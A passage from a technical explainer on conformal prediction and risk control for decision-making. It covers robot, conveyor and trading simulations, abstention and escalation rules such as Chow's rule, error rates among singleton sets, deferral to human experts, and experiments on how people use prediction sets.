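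If the rules are eventually safe and the starting value λ₁ is not already far below λ_safe, the average loss after t ≥ K steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The proof adds up the updates. After t steps, λ has changed by η(tε − total loss), so the total loss equals tε + (λ₁ − final λ)/η. The value of λ never falls more than Kη below λ_safe. Once it has been below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, so λ is no lower at the end of them than at the start.

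Suppose λ₁ = 1, λ_safe = 0 and K = 5, with the same ε and η. The additional term is then (10 + 5)/t, so the average loss is at most 0.20 after 100 steps, 0.065 after 1,000 and 0.0515 after 10,000.

A larger η tightens the bound but also makes the agent's behaviour swing more between bold and cautious. The bound does not reflect any harm from these swings.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version for labelled data, which amounts to conformal risk control applied to decisions. It requires knowing what the loss would have been in each past case if the agent had decided differently. This is easy to work out for X-rays with a known diagnosis and a table of losses. It is much harder for a robot, because people might have moved differently if the robot had. The online version needs only the loss from the decision the agent took.

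### Simulations of a robot, a conveyor belt and a trader

#### Walking through a crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues placed a virtual robot in a recorded video of pedestrians on the Stanford campus. The robot had to cross a busy area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The controller adjusted how heavily the robot's planner penalised being close to people. For comparison, another planner put a prediction set around each pedestrian's predicted path, enlarged the sets after misses and steered around them.

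| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, ignoring people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
| Conservative | Never | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

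With a large enough step size, the controller was faster than the planner with prediction sets and avoided collisions. The planner's sets grew after any wrong prediction, even about someone far away. Sometimes they left the robot no path, so it stood still, and pedestrians occasionally ran into it. The controller reacted only to people who came close.

The last column shows a weakness of the target. The aggressive robot kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, about twice the two-metre target, and still hit someone, so meeting the target did not show that a robot was safe in this scene. Safety depended on how quickly the robot became more cautious when someone approached, and the bound on the average does not guarantee a quick response. These results also come from a single video, with pedestrians who could not react to the robot.

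#### Grasping items from a belt

In the manufacturing example, the agent chooses the speed λ of a conveyor belt, between 0 and 1, and there is no obvious outcome to build a prediction set for. The robot attempts to grasp 10√λ items per period on average, and each attempt fails with probability 0.2λ. The agent does not know these formulas, but it must keep the failure rate at or below 5%.

Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 periods each, the controller performed as well as an agent that knew the right speed in advance, and it kept the average failure rate within the limit. Two standard learning algorithms that try out different speeds both exceeded the limit. One of these algorithms, which aimed to maximise successful grasps, achieved more of them than the controller.

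#### Trading a stock

The trading agent decides every hour whether to buy a simulated stock, bet against it or do nothing. Its loss limit is 25% per year, counting only the hours in which it loses money. Given the simulated volatility of 20%, someone who held the stock all year would lose about 335% on this measure. The limit therefore keeps the agent out of the market most of the time.

Lekeufack and colleagues ran 100 five-year simulations. When the agent's forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with returns, the controller stayed within the loss limit and earned more than every other strategy except one that traded on every forecast and exceeded the limit. When the correlation was −0.05, the controller still kept losses at the limit but did not earn the most. A strategy that calibrated prediction intervals to 90% coverage kept losses far below the limit, and so missed gains when the forecasts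 were good.

### Several moving agents

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) combines the controller with control barrier functions, which are conditions on a robot's movement that prevent collisions as long as they always hold. Checking them requires the motion of everyone nearby, which a robot without communication can only predict. Huriot and Sibai add λ to each condition, so a lower λ makes it stricter.

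The loss measures how much looser the robot's condition was than it would have been with perfect predictions, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative target therefore requires a safety margin. The bound has the same form as before with K = 1, but it assumes that prediction errors have a limit and that some movement always satisfies all the conditions. The results in one scene were as follows.

| Target loss | Average loss | Video frames in collision | Time to goal |
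|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 | 19.2 s |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 | 18.6 s |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 | 14.6 s |
| No adjustment of λ | – | 14 | 13.9 s |

The average loss was close to its target every time, but it was only loosely related to collisions. The robot collided when the target was 0 but not when it was loosened to 0.2. Without adjustment, even a robot with perfect predictions was in collision for 13 frames, because it could not follow its planned velocities exactly. In a second scene, with a target of −0.25, adjusting λ reduced the number of collision frames from 13 to between two and six. Huriot and Sibai state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance. It controls errors in the conditions, and these errors are only one cause of collisions.

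### What can go wrong with a long-run average

#### Losses can come in clusters

In the earlier numerical example, suppose the agent starts at λ = 1 and has 1,000 steps without a loss. Each step raises λ by 0.005, so λ reaches 6. If conditions then turn bad, the agent can incur 64 losses of 1 in a row before λ falls below the safe level of 0. The average loss over all 1,064 steps is still about 6%, and the bound holds.

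A designer can reduce this danger by capping λ. The bound still holds, because a cap can only make the agent more cautious. With a cap of 1, at most 11 such losses could occur in a row. But 11 consecutive collisions would still be unacceptable for most robots, and a long-run average doesn't help an agent whose first serious loss ends its operation.

With conformal risk control, the losses can cluster in one group of patients instead, such as those who need the bedside X-ray machine.

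#### Feedback can be late or missing

The controller reacts only to losses it has observed. Huriot and Sibai's robot learns the true movements one period late, and it collided less often when λ could change faster. If results arrive 50 decisions late, the agent can incur 50 more losses before it reacts.

Missing feedback is worse when it depends on the action. Suppose the hospital used a controller to decide whom to send home. It would learn the condition of everyone it tested, but some ill patients it sent home would go to another hospital or never return. If it recorded those cases as having no loss, λ would rise after mistakes that should lower it. If the hospital heard about only half of these mistakes, it could keep the recorded loss at 5% while the true loss was 10%. Leaving out the cases with unknown results would not help, since the bound would then cover only the cases it had followed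 up.

#### A safe setting may not exist

An agent that reports prediction sets can always report the set of all outcomes, which always contains the truth, but an agent that makes decisions may have no option that is certain to keep the loss low. For example, a robot that stops in a crowd may still be hit. In one of Huriot and Sibai's scenes, a large step size led to conditions so strict that no movement satisfied them all.

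Whether a safe setting exists also depends on what the loss includes. Testing everyone is perfectly safe for a hospital that counts only missed illnesses. But if the hospital also counts a loss of 0.6 for each needless test, and most of its patients are healthy, testing everyone produces an average loss far above a 5% target.

### Trivial caution

Kiyani and colleagues object that a trivially cautious policy can satisfy a bound on risk, so the bound alone cannot show that a policy is good. A hospital that tests everyone, for instance, meets any target for missed illnesses, and the conservative robot never hit anyone but also never reached its goal. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no guarantees on utility.

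Both methods discourage needless caution. Conformal risk control picks the least cautious setting that passes, and the controller reduces caution whenever the loss is below its target. However, two agents can reach the same permitted loss but get very different results.

Calibrating λ cannot turn a poor family of rules into a good one. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and each ill patient sent home counts as a loss of 1. A hospital that chooses at random whom to send home can release 10% of its patients, half of them ill, before its average loss reaches 5%. A hospital with a good classifier might release 40%, one in eight of them ill, for the same average loss. It spares 35% of its patients a needless test, compared with 5% at the first hospital.

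The target also needs a justification. With a 5% failure limit, the conveyor belt runs at λ = 0.25, and the robot has about 4.75 successful grasps and 0.25 failures per period. At full speed, it would have 8 successes and 2 failures. Full speed is better unless the harm from one failure outweighs the benefit of about 1.9 successes. The controller would run the belt at the slower speed even if failures did almost no harm.

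An agent therefore needs an objective as well as a limit. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the highest predicted utility among those whose predicted loss is at most λ, and adjusting λ as before. RAC also combines the two by maximising the average certificate subject to a coverage requirement.

Bai and Ramdas offer another way to separate the limit on expected loss from the objective. They use e-values to certify a menu of actions. An action is on the menu if its loss under each outcome is at most the limit times that outcome's e-value. They prove that the expected loss stays within the limit however the agent chooses from the menu, even if it chooses after seeing the data.

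In the earlier X-ray example, the e-value is 0.8 for a normal lung and 20 for each other condition. With the harsher loss table and a limit of 8 on the average loss, the loss may be at most 6.4 if the patient is healthy and 160 if the patient is ill. Taking no action and testing both qualify, with losses of 0 and 6 for a healthy patient. Antibiotics and quarantine do not, because each has a loss of 8 for a healthy patient. The doctor can choose between the two remaining actions on other grounds, such as how many patients are waiting for a test, and the average loss will be at most 8.

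## When should a system abstain or hand a case to a person?

Instead of acting on a case, a system can decline it (abstention) or pass it to a person or a more reliable process (escalation). For the prediction set {Normal, Pneumonia}, none of the four actions guarantees more than 4, and a radiologist might do better.

Abstention alone would not help this patient, because if nobody takes over the case, the result is the same as taking no action, which is worth 0 for pneumonia. Abstention is more useful when a system answers questions, because the user may be better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

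### Chow's rule for known probabilities

In a 1957 paper on character recognition, C.-K. Chow worked out when a system should abstain. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of c. If the most likely outcome has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer if p is above 1 − c and otherwise abstain, as stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

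At c = 0.2, the system answers when p is above 0.8, so it does not need the exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A prediction set sometimes provides enough information. If a set has conditional coverage at α = 0.2 and contains only pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.8. But a larger set does not show that the system should abstain. The patient with a 0.85 probability of pneumonia has a two-member set at α = 0.05, and the system would still answer under Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

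If being right also has a cost, the system should abstain when its probability of error is above

(cost of abstaining − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right).

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives this ratio as the basis of Chow's threshold.

In 1970, Chow showed that abstaining more often reduces errors, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of this trade-off equals the threshold, c. Another 100 abstentions near the threshold prevent about 20 errors when c = 0.2 and about five when c = 0.05.

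The rule requires the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Prediction sets are an attractive alternative because their coverage does not depend on accurate probabilities.

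### Escalation as one more action

Chow's rule penalizes all errors equally. With a utility table, we can instead add escalation as a fifth action. Suppose a radiologist chooses the best action, worth 10, for 80% of patients and an action worth 2 for the rest, for an average of 8.4. If we subtract 3.4 for the delay and the radiologist's time, escalation is worth 5. For now, we assume this value is the same for every condition.

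For {Normal, Pneumonia}, no action other than escalation guarantees more than 4, so maximin escalates. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, testing guarantees 7, so maximin orders a test. Both sets contain two conditions, so set size doesn't explain the difference. Maximin escalates when no other single action is good enough for every condition in the set.

An agent with probabilities for the conditions would never escalate when escalation is worth 5. If the patient has either a normal lung or pneumonia, the better of no action and antibiotics has an expected utility of at least 5.56, whatever the probability of pneumonia. If all four conditions are possible, the best action has an expected utility of at least 5.41, whatever their probabilities. Escalating for a value of 5 therefore makes sense only if the agent has reason to use maximin. If escalation were worth 6, an agent with probabilities would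 also escalate patients who have either a normal lung or pneumonia when the probability of pneumonia is between 0.4 and 0.5.

The value of 5 is also an average that includes cases where the radiologist chooses badly. In those cases the utility is 2 − 3.4 = −1.4, so a utility certificate of 5 would fail for 20% of escalated patients.

### Three possible triggers

A designer could tell the system to escalate when

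- the set contains more than one outcome,
- more than one action survives a rule such as maximality, or
- the best guarantee is below the value of escalation.

To compare these triggers, suppose the hospital also distinguishes two strains of pneumonia, A and B, that need the same antibiotics.

| Prediction set | More than one outcome | More than one surviving action | Best guarantee below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
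| {Pneumonia} | Act | Act | Act (10) |
| {Strain A, Strain B} | Escalate | Act | Act (10) |
| {Pneumonia, COVID-19} | Escalate | Escalate | Act (7) |
| {Normal, Pneumonia} | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate (4) |

A system that decides when to defer by counting the outcomes in the prediction set will send the radiologist patients whose treatment is already clear. Counting the surviving actions instead avoids this, but it makes no difference under the original X-ray table, where every condition has a different best action.

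Several actions may also survive when one of them is good enough. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, a system that escalated whenever several actions survived would give up a test worth at least 7 for an escalation worth 5. The number of surviving actions shows whether the set leaves only one choice, but not whether a person would do better.

Comparing the guarantee with the value of escalation answers that question, but it requires an estimate of that value. The comparison also ignores outcomes outside the set, so it never escalates a patient whose set has one member. The expected-loss rule can escalate such a patient. For example, suppose escalation has a loss of 5, the set is {Normal} and α = 0.10. Under the harsher loss table, the worst-case expected loss is 10 for no action and 6 for testing. Both exceed 5, so the rule escalates.

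#### What to do with an empty set

An empty set fits none of these triggers because it has no members to count and no meaningful worst case to compare with the value of escalation.

The right response to an empty set depends on the score used to build it. With the first section's score, one minus an outcome's probability, an empty set usually means the case is ambiguous, so Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, send it to the expert with the highest overall accuracy. Scores that add up the probabilities of the most likely outcomes can also produce empty sets when the method includes a random element. Those sets usually indicate extreme confidence, so Bary and colleagues accept the model's prediction.

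An empty set can also mean that a case is unlike the earlier data. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, call rejecting such a case novelty rejection and contrast it with ambiguity rejection, where the set contains both possible outcomes. A hospital that hands both kinds of case to a person should record the type of each rejection, because many empty sets may be a sign that its patients or equipment have changed.

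Filling an empty set with the most probable outcome can make an ambiguous case look certain. The X-ray from the first section, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, would get a set with only one condition, and the system would act.

### Why 95% coverage does not mean 5% error

Suppose a system acts only on singletons (sets with one member) and escalates every other case. Its sets have 95% coverage over 1,000 patients, and the only possible outcomes are healthy and ill. If 600 sets contain both outcomes, they cannot be wrong, so all 50 errors must be among the 400 singletons. The error rate in the cases the system acts on is therefore 12.5%.

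Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula for two outcomes:

error among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

An empty set is always an error, so empty sets account for part of α. If 20 of the 1,000 sets were empty and 400 were still singletons, the error rate among singletons would be (50 − 20)/400 = 7.5%. With more than two outcomes, larger sets can also omit the true outcome, so the formula gives the highest possible error rate among singletons.

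The error rate among singletons can be much higher than the error rate across all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two systems with 90% coverage. In one, 80% of cases get a correct singleton, 10% get a wrong singleton and 10% get both outcomes, so about 11% of singletons are wrong. In the other, 90% of cases get both outcomes and 10% get a wrong singleton, so every singleton is wrong.

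In practice, singletons are often more accurate than other predictions. Mehrtens and colleagues found this in images of seven skin conditions, but they attribute it to the model's own confidence rather than to conformal prediction. An exception is drug-discovery data, where Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès found that more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong at α = 0.01 (reported in *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren, 2024). This can happen if such sets make up at most about 3% of the total.

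#### Changing the level or the score

Lowering α reduces errors but also tends to reduce the number of singletons. If α = 0.02 still left 400 singletons and 20 of them were wrong, their error rate would be 5%. If it left only 200, with the same 20 errors, the rate would be 10%.

A hospital can estimate this trade-off without new labels by counting the empty sets and singletons at each level. But the formula is exact only for a version of conformal prediction that receives each true outcome before making the next prediction. With one fixed calibration set, the overall error rate may differ from α, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier work did not account for this difference.

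Some error and escalation rates may also be unattainable. In one experiment, a predictor that compared each chemical with its nearest neighbour produced singletons for at most about 40% of cases at any α, so it would have escalated at least about 60%.

A different score can yield more singletons at the same coverage. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets to balance a high share of singletons against a small average size. With two outcomes and no empty sets, raising the share of singletons from 40% to 60% at α = 0.05 would lower the error rate among singletons from 12.5% to 8.3%. With more outcomes, the extra singletons may include errors that were previously in larger sets.

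### Calibrating on the cases the system selects

Jin and Ren aim for coverage of at least 1−α among the cases a rule selects, such as those whose prediction set contains a single label. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, because a selected case is not exchangeable with all the calibration cases. Their method, JOMI, recalibrates using only the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected.

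1. Swap the selected patient with one of the calibration patients.
2. Apply the selection rule again. Keep the calibration patient if the rule selects them in the new patient's place.
3. Repeat this for every calibration patient, and compute a new threshold from the scores of those kept.
4. Build the selected patient's set with the new threshold.

The new patient's condition is unknown, so the method may need to repeat these steps for each possible condition.

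Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration X-rays and an initial threshold of 0.88, and that 399 of the X-rays have singleton sets, 49 of them wrong. The new threshold at α = 0.05 is the 380th smallest score among the 399 (ignoring small changes that the swaps make to the initial threshold), which is one of the 49 scores above 0.88. If it is 0.94, a condition needs a probability of 0.06 to enter the set, instead of 0.12. A patient with a 0.90 probability of pneumonia and a 0.08 probability of a normal lung moves from {Pneumonia} to {Normal, Pneumonia}, and the hospital escalates the case.

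The guarantee applies to everyone the rule initially selected, not separately to those who still have a singleton afterwards. A hospital that acts only on the remaining singletons has made a second selection. Suppose 250 of 400 selected patients still have a singleton. If all 20 permitted errors are in this group, 8% of their sets are wrong, compared with 5% across all 400. Jin and Ren mention work by Gazin and colleagues (2024) that avoids this problem by calibrating the selection and the sets together.

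Mehrtens and colleagues recommend against using prediction sets for this purpose. They prefer a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, which acts only when the model's highest probability is above a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that accuracy on the accepted cases reaches the target, with a high-probability guarantee like that of Learn then Test. This controls the error rate the hospital cares about, but it can require a lot of data. On images of possible tumour tissue, once the system was rejecting 40% of cases, Mehrtens and colleagues needed far more calibration data to guarantee any further gain in accuracy.

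When cases arrive one at a time, the goal in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) is to control the probability of an error given that the system selected the case and everything that came before. If the selection rule is the agent's choice of action, this goal is close to the action-conditional coverage discussed earlier.

### Systems that abstain or defer

#### Robots that ask for help

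KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example in robotics. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot, and conformal prediction turns their scores into a set. If the set contains one step, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose. Henrik Olsson and colleagues proposed a similar use of large sets in pathology in 2022.

Despite the errors among singletons, marginal coverage at α = 0.05 ensures that the robot and the person together succeed at least 95% of the time, provided the person always chooses correctly when the set contains a correct step. It does not limit the error rate to 5% when the robot acts alone. If 400 of 1,000 cases were singletons, the robot could be wrong in 50 of them, or 12.5%. If the person also chose wrongly in 10% of the other 600 cases, the combined success rate would fall to 89%.

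#### Language models

Conformal Language Modeling (Quach et al., 2024) calibrates how a language model samples and rejects answers so that the resulting set has guaranteed coverage. A designer could also use conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Requiring more confidence before answering never increases this loss, so the method can keep wrong answers below 5% of all questions. But if the model answers only 40% of the questions, up to 12.5% of its answers could be wrong.

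Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use interval dominance instead. They make five versions of one language model, each with its own small set of added trained weights. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any version gives it. The model commits to an answer if interval dominance leaves only that one, and otherwise presents all that remain.

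They tested the rule on three models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Committed on 73–91%, with 89–98% of those answers correct |
| Multiple choice, with a supporting fact replaced | Commitment fell from 87–92% to 65–71% |
| Questions about a passage, with the passage replaced | Commitment fell from 31–48% to 4–8% |

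Interval dominance has no adjustable threshold, but using it still implies an assumption about how much harm a wrong answer does. Manchingal and colleagues also derive a version in which a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0. The model then answers if the lower probability is at least κ/(1+κ). This is Chow's rule with a lower probability in place of a known one. Interval dominance made almost the same choices as this version at κ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold should be 0.95, so interval dominance would answer too often.

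Manchingal and colleagues measure the rule's accuracy but do not guarantee it. The five versions share a base model, so they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement also does not indicate how much is at stake. One model committed on 97% of harmful prompts and 38% of benign ones, because all five versions refused the harmful ones. An operator who wants a person to see harmful requests therefore needs a separate trigger.

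Interval dominance also doesn't specify how many classes must survive before a system should abstain. The classifier in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) abstains only when every class survives, and otherwise reports the smaller set. On 30 tabular datasets, its sets contained the true class 92% of the time.

#### Choosing among several experts

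The learning-to-defer approach trains a model to decide when a person should take over. It usually needs many cases labelled by every expert, and a change in the team may require retraining. Bary and colleagues replace this training with prediction sets.

1. If the set has one member, accept the model's prediction.
2. If it has several, look at each expert's past cases where both the true outcome and the expert's answer were in the set.
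3. Send the case to the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases.

When the prediction set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, the method might choose a lung specialist over a radiologist who is more accurate overall. It can also overrate an expert, because it ignores the expert's answers that fall outside the set. Suppose an expert saw 100 patients with pneumonia or COVID-19, called 40 of them healthy and correctly diagnosed 57 of the other 60. The method would estimate this expert's accuracy at 95%, although only 57% of the diagnoses were right.

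Bary and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions, using nine simulated experts, and compared it with several trained methods. The last column shows the most accurate of these trained methods.

| Image model | Model alone | Best expert | Conformal method (share deferred) | Trained method (share deferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.6% (39%) | 89.2% (15%) |
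| VGG-11 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.0% (37%) | 90.2% (12%) |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 90.8% (32%) | 90.2% (7%) |

The conformal method was about as accurate as the trained one and used 840 labels per expert instead of 8,000, but it deferred two to five times as many cases. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the trained method's better image model, which was trained for 50 more rounds.

They also chose α by trying different levels on labelled cases and keeping the one with the highest team accuracy. The level therefore divided the work between the model and the experts but did not limit the error rate among the cases the model kept.

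### What safe escalation requires

#### Coverage that holds in deployment

Escalating uncertain cases cannot catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target in the new clinics, and recalibrating with 1,000 images from those clinics restored it.

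Coverage can also fail when only the mix of conditions changes, as researchers showed by resampling images from the original clinics. Suppose the prediction sets contain the truth for 98% of healthy patients and 83% of ill ones. If 20% of patients are ill, overall coverage is 95%. If an outbreak raises that share to 40%, overall coverage falls to 92%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged. A hospital that can predict the new mix can reweight its calibration data to match. Otherwise, it needs new labelled cases.

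#### A person who does better on the escalated cases

A person can improve a model's results without being more accurate than the model overall. In the skin-lesion test, the best expert was slightly less accurate than every model, but each model did much better with the experts than alone. The experts helped because they and the models had difficulty with different images. But the experts were simulated, so the test does not show how often this happens in real clinics.

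Escalation is worth less if the same X-rays are difficult for both the system and the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist is right for 80% of all patients but only 60% of those the system escalates. The value of escalation falls from 5 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 3.4 = 3.4. For {Normal, Pneumonia}, the maximin choice is then to order a test, which guarantees 4. The hospital therefore has to measure the radiologist's accuracy on escalated cases. The result may also change if the radiologist sees the prediction set, as the next section discusses.

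#### Enough capacity

A clinic with 1,000 skin images a day and enough experts to read 150 could use the trained method with any of the three image models. The conformal method would send the experts at least 320 images. Bary and colleagues point out that overworked experts make more mistakes, so a long queue also makes each escalation less useful.

Demand for human review may be highest when the system is working badly. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the supporting facts in a multiple-choice test, the share of questions on which the system didn't commit to a single answer rose from 8–13% to 29–35%. A review team with just enough people for normal conditions would then face about three times as many cases.

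If people can review only a fixed number of cases, the system has to compare cases with one another. With Jin and Ren's method, for example, a hospital could select the 20 patients with the highest predicted risk each day, and their prediction sets would still have the stated coverage. The selection rule can depend on all the new patients, as long as it does not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

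#### A tolerable cost of delay

The tests by Bary and colleagues and by Manchingal and colleagues did not include waiting times, so an agent has to estimate separately how much delay lowers the value of escalation. If each hour of waiting lowers it by 0.5, an escalation worth 5 at the start is worth 4 after two hours, the same value that testing guarantees for {Normal, Pneumonia}.

Delay may also do more harm in some conditions than in others. Suppose escalation is worth 7 for a healthy patient, who can wait, but only 3 for a patient with pneumonia. The average may still be 5, but the guaranteed value over {Normal, Pneumonia} is 3, so maximin selects a test. In the driving example, the car can wait for a person only if it has somewhere safe to stop.

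## Does showing a person the set improve the decision?

A system can also show its prediction set to a person who decides every case, rather than escalating only some cases. For example, a doctor might see {Pneumonia, COVID-19} next to an X-ray. The set is then only advice, so its value depends on how the doctor uses it.

### How a person might use a set

Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies, which differ in what they assume the person knows. To compare them, suppose that 60% of a hospital's patients are healthy, 20% have pneumonia, 10% have COVID-19 and 10% have lung opacity, and that of the patients whose set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, 75% have COVID-19, 20% have pneumonia and 5% have lung opacity. With α = 0.05 and the original utilities, the doctor might reason as follows.

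| Strategy | What the doctor knows | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from past sets | How often each condition occurred with this set | 0.20 | 0.75 | Quarantine |
| Check the set against base rates | How common each condition is in the hospital | 0.63 | 0.32 | Antibiotics |
| Divide probability equally | Only the set | 0.50 | 0.50 | Testing |
| Guard against the worst case | Only the set | – | – | Testing |

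Quarantine is the best choice for someone who relies on the set alone, because that choice is based on the true frequencies. The doctor who checks the set against base rates gives its members a total probability of 0.95 and divides this in proportion to how common they are, two to one in favour of pneumonia. This would be correct if the hospital had sorted patients into non-overlapping groups, one of which was "pneumonia or COVID-19". But most pneumonia patients may have easy-to-read X-rays and get the set {Pneumonia}, in which case most of the patients who get the larger set have COVID-19.

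A doctor who knew exactly how every X-ray relates to every condition would gain nothing from the set, so sets can help only people who know less. Sets may also save effort, because a person may not have time to consider a thousand possible labels, and a short list directs attention to a few.

People use sets in different ways. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants chose a label themselves and then checked whether the set contained it, while others read the set before looking closely at the image. Some uses don't require picking one label. In interviews described by Hullman and colleagues, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

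### What the doctor knows and the model does not

An unranked set has no single best use even for a doctor who knows nothing else, and private information makes the choice harder.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients the set {Pneumonia}, and 950 of them have pneumonia while the other 50 have COVID-19. The doctor also asks whether anyone at home has COVID-19, which the model cannot determine from the X-ray. Fifty patients say yes, and 40 of them have COVID-19. The set is right for 95% of the 1,000 patients but for only 20% of the 50 who said yes. For those who said yes, quarantine has an expected utility of 8.6, compared with 4.4 for antibiotics, so the doctor should ignore the set.

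A doctor who has not asked the patient this question should usually follow the set. The hospital therefore cannot give all its doctors the same rule for overriding the set unless it knows what each one has learned about the patient and how often the set is wrong in such cases. A doctor may not know how often the set is wrong in these cases either. The calibration data do not record what patients said in conversation, so the doctor cannot tell from coverage how much weight to give the patient's answer.

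### Should people be free to leave the set?

If people override sets badly, a designer might make them choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people recruited online. They made 194,407 predictions about distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, with 16 possible labels. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any label.

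People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive value of α, even though a person in the strict version must be wrong whenever a non-empty set omits the true label. At 95% coverage, people have to choose correctly from 80% of the sets that contain the true label to match their unaided accuracy, and from 89% to match the classifier.

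Letting people choose a label outside the set helps only if they can tell which sets are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sets omit the true label, and people choose a label outside all 50, finding the right one 30 times. If they also choose outside 50 sets that contain the true label, and lose 40 answers they would have got right, the option lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

The result may not carry over to the doctor. The participants saw the same photographs as the classifier and had no other information, whereas a strict system would force the doctor to give 40 patients with COVID-19 antibiotics or another pneumonia treatment.

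#### Finding the best level by experiment

Higher coverage makes the set more likely to contain the true label, but it also leaves people with more labels to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore look for the α at which people are most accurate. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one on people would take a long time.

An assumption called counterfactual monotonicity speeds up the search. Under this assumption, someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and someone who picks a wrong label would also have failed with any larger set. One answer at the middle threshold then determines the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds for that image, so about seven answers can replace 120.

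Nobody can verify this assumption, since it concerns what the same person would have done in the same situation with a different set. But it implies that, among sets that contain the truth, people are more accurate on average with smaller ones. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found this for all but very easy images.

### Do sets work better than other advice?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each combination. Participants saw either no model output, the model's three most likely labels or a conformal set. The researchers matched the target coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists and told participants what it was. Participants could choose any label, and they saw the correct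 answer after each response.

The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among participants.

| Task | Labels | Average conformal set | Sets against no help | Sets against three labels | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from unusual angles, shown for 0.22 s | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
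| Emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Type of a named person, place or thing | 10 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people shown conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown three labels. Conformal sets clearly saved time only on the naming task.

Most of the benefit seems to come from sets with one label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with larger sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before at each set size, but fewer sets had only one label. People shown a list that always has three labels cannot tell from it when the model is nearly sure.

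The trial does not show that people should make these decisions. On the emotion and naming tasks, the model's top label was right more often than people were with any kind of help. Someone who always accepted the top label on the emotion task would have been right 67.2% of the time instead of 59.1%. People did better than the model only on the object task.

#### Against a single label or a stated confidence

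No group in this trial saw a single label. Varun Babbar and colleagues had compared sets with single labels in 2022, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters hand-picked the images to highlight cases where the single label was wrong or the sets were small.

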